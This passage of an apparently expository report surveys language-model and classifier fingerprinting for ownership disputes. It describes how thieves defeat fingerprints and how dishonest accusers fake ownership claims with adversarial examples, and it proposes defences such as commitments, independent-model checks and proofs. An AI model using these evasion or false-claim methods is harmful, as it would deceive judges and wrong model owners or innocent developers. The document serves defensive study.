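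| ProFLingo | Wrong answers forced by a string of tokens | 100% | Almost none |
| RoFL | Replies to optimised random strings | 100% | Almost none |

These figures are for lenient checks, in which the owner accepts the expected words anywhere in the answer. For EditMF, the owner also asks each question in four ways and needs only one correct answer. When the answer had to begin with the expected words, Chain&Hash failed on every question.

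Nasery and colleagues write in their abstract that the attacks completely bypass all ten schemes. Their main results are slightly weaker: eight schemes failed 100 percent of the time, EditMF failed 94 percent of the time, and a watermark that spreads its signal over many words failed 65 percent of the time. That watermark trains the model to favour a secret set of tokens when it discusses certain subjects, much like Gloaguen and colleagues' mark for questions in French. The pattern also appeared in about 35 percent of texts on other subjects, which gave the attackers enough information to weaken it.

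An owner may still be able to prove ownership when most fingerprints fail. The Chain&Hash test used 128 questions, so a 95 percent failure rate leaves about six matches, and a 65 percent rate leaves about 45. Even six matches could be strong evidence if each expected reply is a random word that an independent model would almost never give. The owner would have to set the required number of matches in advance and check how often independent models reach it, since a lenient check also makes accidental matches more likely.

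Newer methods avoid some of these weaknesses. TOPF uses neither gibberish nor set replies, so a thief would have to change how the model writes in general, which could make the model less useful. But TOPF's main tests do not show how well it would resist this. Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice method, also from 2026, still relies on optimised prefixes, many of which would probably be blocked by a filter for unnatural text.

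## False ownership claims and the evidence a judge should require

A dishonest accuser can also make a fingerprint test produce a wrong verdict. In most methods the owner generates the test inputs, so a high matching rate is evidence of copying only if the owner followed the method's instructions. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser who ignores those instructions can win a claim against an independent model built after the accuser prepared the claim.

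### What the accuser submits

In a dispute, the accuser says that the suspect's model derives from the accuser's own, the suspect denies it, and a judge decides. The accuser's claim consists of test inputs $\mathbf{x}$, their expected labels $\mathbf{y}$, any extra material the method needs (such as MetaV's verifier network), and a *commitment*.

A commitment fixes the claim at a certain date without revealing it. In its simplest form, the accuser combines the claim with a secret random number $r$ and applies a cryptographic hash function $H$, which turns data of any size into a short string:

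$$c = H(\text{accuser}, P, \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}, r)$$

The accuser then publishes $c$ somewhere that records the date. Nobody can work out the model or the test inputs from $c$. If the accuser later changes a single weight or pixel, the hash changes, and finding another model with the same hash is practically impossible. In a dispute, the accuser gives the judge the original data, and the judge recalculates $c$.

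The judge accepts the claim if it passes four checks:

1. The accuser's own model gives enough of the expected labels.
2. The suspect model does too.
3. The commitment matches the accuser's identity, model and test inputs.
4. Its timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

Most ownership methods Liu and colleagues surveyed do not explicitly require a timestamp, but the researchers added this requirement to make their attack as difficult as possible.

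### Inputs that most models get wrong

An honest owner looks for inputs to which derived models give the expected wrong label and independent models do not. None of the four checks tests independent models, so a dishonest accuser can use inputs to which they also give that label.

Suppose that in the two-class example the input (2.2, 1.2) is a photograph that belongs to class A, and that small alterations do not change what it shows. An honest owner moves it just past the protected model's boundary, to (1.9, 0.9), where the protected model classifies it as B and independent model 1 still classifies it as A. A dishonest accuser moves it further, to (1.5, 0.5), where the margins for A are −1.0 for the protected model, −0.6 for independent model 1 and −1.4 for independent model 2. All three misclassify it as B, so both independent models appear to be copies.

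For real networks, the accuser relies on the transferability of adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues strengthened this effect by training $n$ extra independent models $F_1, \ldots, F_n$ and altering each image to maximise

$$L\big(P(\hat{x}), f(x)\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(F_j(\hat{x}), f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct label, and the loss $L$ is high when a model gives that label a low probability. The accuser takes 100 small gradient steps and records the wrong label that results. The conferrable-example method does the opposite with its independent models.

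In the hardest setting, the accuser's and suspect's models had different architectures and shared no training images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers split the data in two and trained the accuser's wide ResNet on one part and the suspect's ResNet-34 on the other. They did the same with ten ImageNet classes. The third suspect was Amazon's Rekognition service, which recognises facial features. The researchers did not know its architecture or training data, so they trained the accuser's model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

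Each claim used 100 test inputs. The table gives the suspect's matching rate, in percent, when the accuser presented these inputs as conferrable examples. The last two columns give the judge's mixed threshold and the strictest threshold, which is the lowest matching rate among known copies.

| Suspect | Different architecture and data | Same architecture, different data | Different architecture, same data | Mixed threshold | Strictest threshold |
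|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 57.5 | 87 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 72.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 | 30 | 46 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68.4 | – | – | 28.5 | 36 |

Every false claim succeeded, even at the threshold most favourable to the suspect. A judge could not have solved this by raising the threshold, because on CIFAR-10 a threshold above 94.3 percent would also have cleared some real copies, which matched on as few as 87 percent of honestly generated inputs.

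The attack takes little compute. Generating the CIFAR-10 claim took 14 minutes on one graphics card, and training the ten extra models took another three hours. The accuser can then use the same claim against any number of later models. The accuser's own model does not have to be very accurate, since one with 75 percent accuracy was enough to pass the mixed threshold against a suspect with 86.3 percent.

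The accuser needs training data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer. But the Amazon result suggests that public data can be similar enough for a common task. The attack also worked at the mixed threshold against all four watermarking schemes that Liu and colleagues tested, and against dataset inference. To attack dataset inference, the accuser alters the supposedly private images so that other models also respond to them as they would to training data.

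### Easy inputs and selected texts

Methods that compare whole outputs, such as ModelDiff and sample correlation, don't require wrong answers. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked these methods with photographs altered to make the correct label more obvious. Any competent classifier would label these photographs confidently, so independent models would produce nearly the same outputs.

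In a dog-breed recognition task, the attack on ModelDiff reduced the average distance between the protected model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Derived models averaged 0.108, so the independent models now looked more closely related to the protected model than real copies did. The attack was less successful against Zest, where the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the derived models' 0.095.

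Even when the weights are available, a false claim can still succeed if the accuser chooses the texts or tokens for the comparison. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, attacked HuRef by repeatedly changing a list of tokens and keeping the versions that made two unrelated models look most alike. After 100 rounds, the similarity between HuRef's compressed vectors for Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B had risen from 28 to 95 percent. HuRef turns these vectors into pictures of dogs, and the pictures also came to look alike.

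The same researchers raised the REEF scores of unrelated models just by switching to another public collection of texts. Seven models unrelated to Llama-2-7B scored between 0.19 and 0.24 with TruthfulQA, but between 0.59 and 0.68 with SST2, a collection of sentences labelled as positive or negative. Derived models usually score above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 would still have cleared all seven. A false claim could succeed if a judge set a lower threshold using one collection and the accuser then submitted results from another.

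SELF avoids this by using no inputs. It computes singular values and eigenvalues from products of the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which stay the same when a thief reorders or transforms the weights. On the LeafBench collection, it detected 97.9 percent of derived models at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 88.8 percent for HuRef. The judge needs both models' weights to use it.

### What a timestamp prevents

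A thief could copy a model, extract a fingerprint from the copy and accuse the real owner of theft. If the owner made a timestamped commitment to the model in March and the thief made one in June, the judge can see that the owner had it first. Timestamps also stop an accuser from designing test inputs for a particular suspect model after its release.

Timestamping does not stop an accuser from preparing a general claim in advance and waiting for victims. An honest developer is safe from that claim only if they committed to their model before the accuser committed to the claim. A timestamp also proves only that somebody had the model on that date, so a thief could register a model that its owner never registered.

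Without timestamps, false claims are easier to make and harder to detect. The accuser can query the suspect model and find inputs that match it but no other independent model. These inputs look just like an honest fingerprint of a stolen model.

The infrastructure for timestamped commitments hardly exists. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with one. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a registry that nobody has set up, and suggest that patent and copyright offices or AI regulators could run one. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) still assumes that a trusted third party holds the commitments. Platforms that host models could also keep the records. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) relies on this to prevent an accuser from altering a model's starting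 weights after the fact.

### Testing the claim on other models

The judge can train several independent models and run the accuser's test inputs on them. Liu and colleagues propose rejecting the claim if all these models appear to be copies. This would catch the attacks in the table, because their inputs fool most models for the same task.

A more careful accuser could choose inputs that make only 30 percent of independent models look like copies. If the judge rejects the claim only when all ten of the judge's models match, the chance of rejection is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. Yet the claim would succeed against three in ten honest developers. If the judge instead rejects the claim when any of the ten models matches, it passes only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8 percent, of the time. A claim whose inputs match 5 percent of independent models would still pass 60 percent of the time, and the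 judge would need 59 models to reduce its chance of passing to below 5 percent.

The stricter rule also rejects some fingerprints made in good faith, since their test inputs sometimes match independent models by accident. This is acceptable because a fingerprint that matches the judge's own models is poor evidence, whatever the accuser intended.

An accuser could also file many claims to collect enough outputs from the judge's models to imitate them, then design inputs that match most independent models but not the judge's. Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The judge could also train new models for each dispute, at greater expense.

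An honest developer can use adversarial training to make a model harder to fool. When Liu and colleagues did this with the CIFAR-10 suspect, its matching rate fell from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, below the mixed threshold. But its accuracy also fell, from 86.3 to 83.1 percent, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It would be unfair to expect innocent developers to accept these drawbacks, and an accuser can partly overcome the defence by altering the images more.

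### Test inputs generated by the judge

A more direct remedy is for the judge to generate the test inputs. The owner then has to commit only to the model. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the model, and the judge checks it against the commitment and runs the fingerprinting method on it. Most owners will never have a dispute, so this also saves them the work of generating a fingerprint for every model.

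The judge should choose the starting images and random numbers after the owner has committed, so that the owner cannot prepare for them. This is easier with the Anna Karenina Heuristic than with AnaFP, because the judge needs only new photographs and the protected model's answers to them. AnaFP would also require a dozen or so surrogate models.

Even if the judge generates the fingerprint inputs, the accuser still controls how the protected model was trained. Someone planning a false claim could train it to imitate the average answer of many independent models, so that it makes the same mistakes as most classifiers. Innocent suspects might then match the fingerprint, so the judge should also test the inputs on independent models. For dataset inference, having the judge generate the fingerprint doesn't help, because the accuser can manipulate the private data before committing to it.

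The owner must also trust the judge with the model, which may be worth more than the dispute.

### Proofs that the accuser followed the method

An owner could replace some of this trust with a zero-knowledge proof, like the one HuRef uses to link its images to a model. The proof would show that the test inputs came from running the prescribed method on the committed model, without revealing the model's weights.

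Liu and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the model's training, since the accuser could otherwise manipulate the model. They thought this took far too much computation, and for large models it still does. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

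In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one step of a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute takes two to four minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, partly because the proof must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, one step involves about 2.9 terabytes of data.

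Proving what a finished model does takes much less computation. In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer first commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

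This method could be useful in a fingerprinting dispute because it proves an answer's probability under the protected model, which the simple baseline in the TOPF experiments uses to score a suspect's answers. A judge could collect 20 answers from the suspect and have the owner prove their probabilities, without the judge seeing the owner's weights. The proofs would take about 45 minutes by this estimate, and somewhat longer in practice because the 131 seconds do not cover every operation.

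A valid proof can still support a false ownership claim if the statement it proves is also true of models the claimant doesn't own. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, which lets an owner prove that a model responds to a secret watermark input without revealing that input. The proof would still be valid if the secret input were an adversarial example that fools every model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more complete approach, ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data, and auditors can ask further questions later. But even a proof that the model was trained correctly and the fingerprint generated correctly would not rule out an honest mistake, because independent models also match some correctly generated fingerprints.

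### Fixing the pattern of answers in advance

FIT-Print limits the accuser's choice of expected answers. The owner registers a target pattern of 256 bits, such as a 16 × 16 black-and-white logo, and then alters 256 images so that the protected model's responses reproduce the pattern.

In one version, each bit depends on how much the alteration changes the model's output. If $o_i$ and $o'_i$ are the outputs for the original and altered image, the bit is the sign of

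$$\frac{o_i \cdot o'_i}{\|o_i\|\,\|o'_i\|} - \cos\frac{\pi}{8}$$

The cosine of $\pi/8$ is 0.92, so a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the two outputs gives a bit of +1, and a similarity of 0.80 gives −1. The judge reads the suspect's 256 bits and counts how many differ from the target.

If an independent model's bits were like coin tosses, about 128 would be wrong. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest share of wrong bits that still counts as a match, and Shao and colleagues choose it so that

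$$\sum_{d=0}^{\lfloor 256\tau \rfloor} \binom{256}{d} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} \leq 10^{-9}$$

This gives $\tau = 0.316$, so a suspect with at most 80 wrong bits counts as derived.

In its developers' tests, FIT-Print recognised all 48 derived models, including eight distilled ones, and produced no false matches in 144 comparisons with independent models. IPGuard produced false matches in 31 percent of the same comparisons, and sample correlation did so in 40 percent. However, all 144 comparisons involved models descended from just four originals, which covered two architectures and two sets of training images. No two originals shared both the same architecture and the same training images, so the tests left out the hardest case.

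The limit of one in a billion is also less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that an independent model's bits are random, and real models' bits aren't. When the suspect model returned only labels, independent models got an average of 36.9 percent of the bits wrong in this version of the method. Fewer than one in 50,000 random patterns would come that close to the target.

Shao and colleagues tested FIT-Print against false ownership claims by including independent models in the search for test inputs. This barely changed the number of wrong bits, so the claims failed. They argue that it is harder to make other models give one chosen answer than to make them all err in some way. That is plausible, but Liu and colleagues also attacked two watermarking schemes that require chosen labels, and independent models with a different architecture and training data gave the chosen labels 69.3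 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6 percent on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that FIT-Print resists false claims.

In every model, an unaltered image gives two identical outputs, and therefore a cosine of 1 and a bit of +1. An accuser who registered a blank pattern as the target could therefore claim any classifier without altering any images. The registry should reject such patterns or, better, assign each owner a random one.

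### Secret keys

In *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a registration authority assigns each owner a secret key of 32 random hexadecimal digits (about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities) and uses it to set up a small network that scrambles text. The owner fine-tunes the language model to unscramble the text. In a dispute, the judge scrambles a sentence, sends it to the suspect model and checks whether the reply resembles the original sentence.

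An independent model has never learned to unscramble text for that key. The accuser chooses neither the key nor the sentences, so they cannot tune either one to produce a false match. Xiong and colleagues tried random strings and wrong keys, including one almost identical to the right one, on 11 marked models, and none worked. The judge uses a new sentence in each dispute, so a thief who learns one from an earlier case gains little.

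iSeal is a watermark because the owner has to train the model to respond to the key, and this training can reduce performance. The average score on a set of language tests fell from 59 to 56 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 64 to 55 percent for Mistral-7B.

Random keys have a statistical advantage over ordinary fingerprints because a judge can calculate how an independent model should score without collecting any independent models. In the watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues add to a model's French answers, a secret key marks a quarter of all tokens as favoured at each step. An independent model should pick favoured tokens about 25 percent of the time, however it was trained. In 1,000 tokens, the expected number is 250, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 13.7. A suspect model that picks 330 is 5.8 standard deviations above chance.

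The calculation is valid only if the owner could not choose the key after seeing the suspect's answers. The same applies to Chain&Hash, which uses a hash function to determine the expected answers to ten questions. According to *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), two correct answers establish ownership, with a false positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. But an accuser who could keep trying new sets of questions on an existing model would succeed after about 22,000 attempts on average. The owner therefore has to commit to the questions before the suspect model appears.

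Strong marks can also do more damage than standard tests show. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, re-examined the French watermark in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on French test questions had fallen only from 64 to 61 percent. But when the model wrote stories in French, their perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and another language model's rating of them fell from 7.8 to 3.7. Hwang and colleagues reduce the damage by favouring only tokens that are nearly as probable under the original model as its most likely token.

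### From commitment to verdict

These remedies cover different weaknesses, so a judge should combine them. For an ordinary fingerprint, the procedure could be:

1. Before releasing or sharing the model, the owner commits to its weights and the owner's identity with a trusted timestamp, and keeps the training logs and checkpoints.
2. The judge publishes the fingerprinting method, the number of test inputs and the rule for setting the threshold before accepting any claims.
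3. When the owner makes a claim, the judge checks the model against the commitment and compares its date with the suspect's commitment or release.
4. The judge generates the test inputs from the committed model, using new random numbers and data that the owner did not supply.
5. The judge runs them on independent models, including some with the same architecture and similar training data. If too many match, the judge rejects the fingerprint.
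6. The judge sends the inputs to the suspect model without warning its operator, who might otherwise change the answers.
7. If the result is positive, the judge asks for the suspect's weights and training records and applies a second method that could not easily make the same error.
8. The judge reports the matching rate, how the independent models scored, and either "derived" or "not shown".

A judge should be least willing to skip the fifth step, because it protects the suspect from both dishonest and mistaken claims. The last step guards against declaring a model independent when the test may have missed a distilled copy.

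Training records let an innocent developer respond to the evidence, as Upstage did in the Solar dispute, but a judge cannot assume they are genuine. In proof-of-learning, a developer saves intermediate versions of a model and the data used at each stage, so that a judge can repeat the training. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which a thief produced valid-looking records using fewer resources than the original training. Records would be harder to fake afterwards if the developer had committed to them during training.

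No court or agency is known to follow this procedure. For the many models that have no commitment, the judge can still carry out the later steps but must rely on public release dates and other documents to establish which model came first.

### Derivation and wrongdoing

Even a correct verdict of "derived" does not show that anyone broke the law. The developer may have had permission, and the legal position may depend on how the copying happened:

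| How the suspect model was made | What the accuser still has to establish |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning weights released under an open licence | That the developer broke the licence, for example by omitting a required attribution |
| Using leaked or stolen weights | How the developer got them, and which law protects them |
| Distilling a model through a paid service | That the developer accepted terms forbidding this, and that those terms are enforceable |
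| Training on the model's outputs found online | That the developer owed the accuser any duty at all |

A black-box fingerprint may give the same result in all four cases. A comparison of weights can usually separate copied weights from distillation.

Copyright is an uncertain basis for a complaint about distillation. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, notes that copyright protects original human expression and that an American court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author. If a language model's answers have no human author, nobody owns the copyright in them, so training another model on them does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine.

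Karim also argues that distillation reproduces a model's behaviour rather than its text or code, and copyright does not cover ideas, systems or methods of operation. In *Lotus v. Borland*, an American court applied that rule even to the menu structure of a spreadsheet program.

Neither argument settles a case about stolen weights, where the thief copies the files, or a claim for breach of contract, which depends on what the parties agreed. Anthropic's complaint against the three Chinese laboratories, for example, involves fraudulent accounts as well as distillation. To prove the accounts were fraudulent, the company would need account records and the terms of service rather than a fingerprint.
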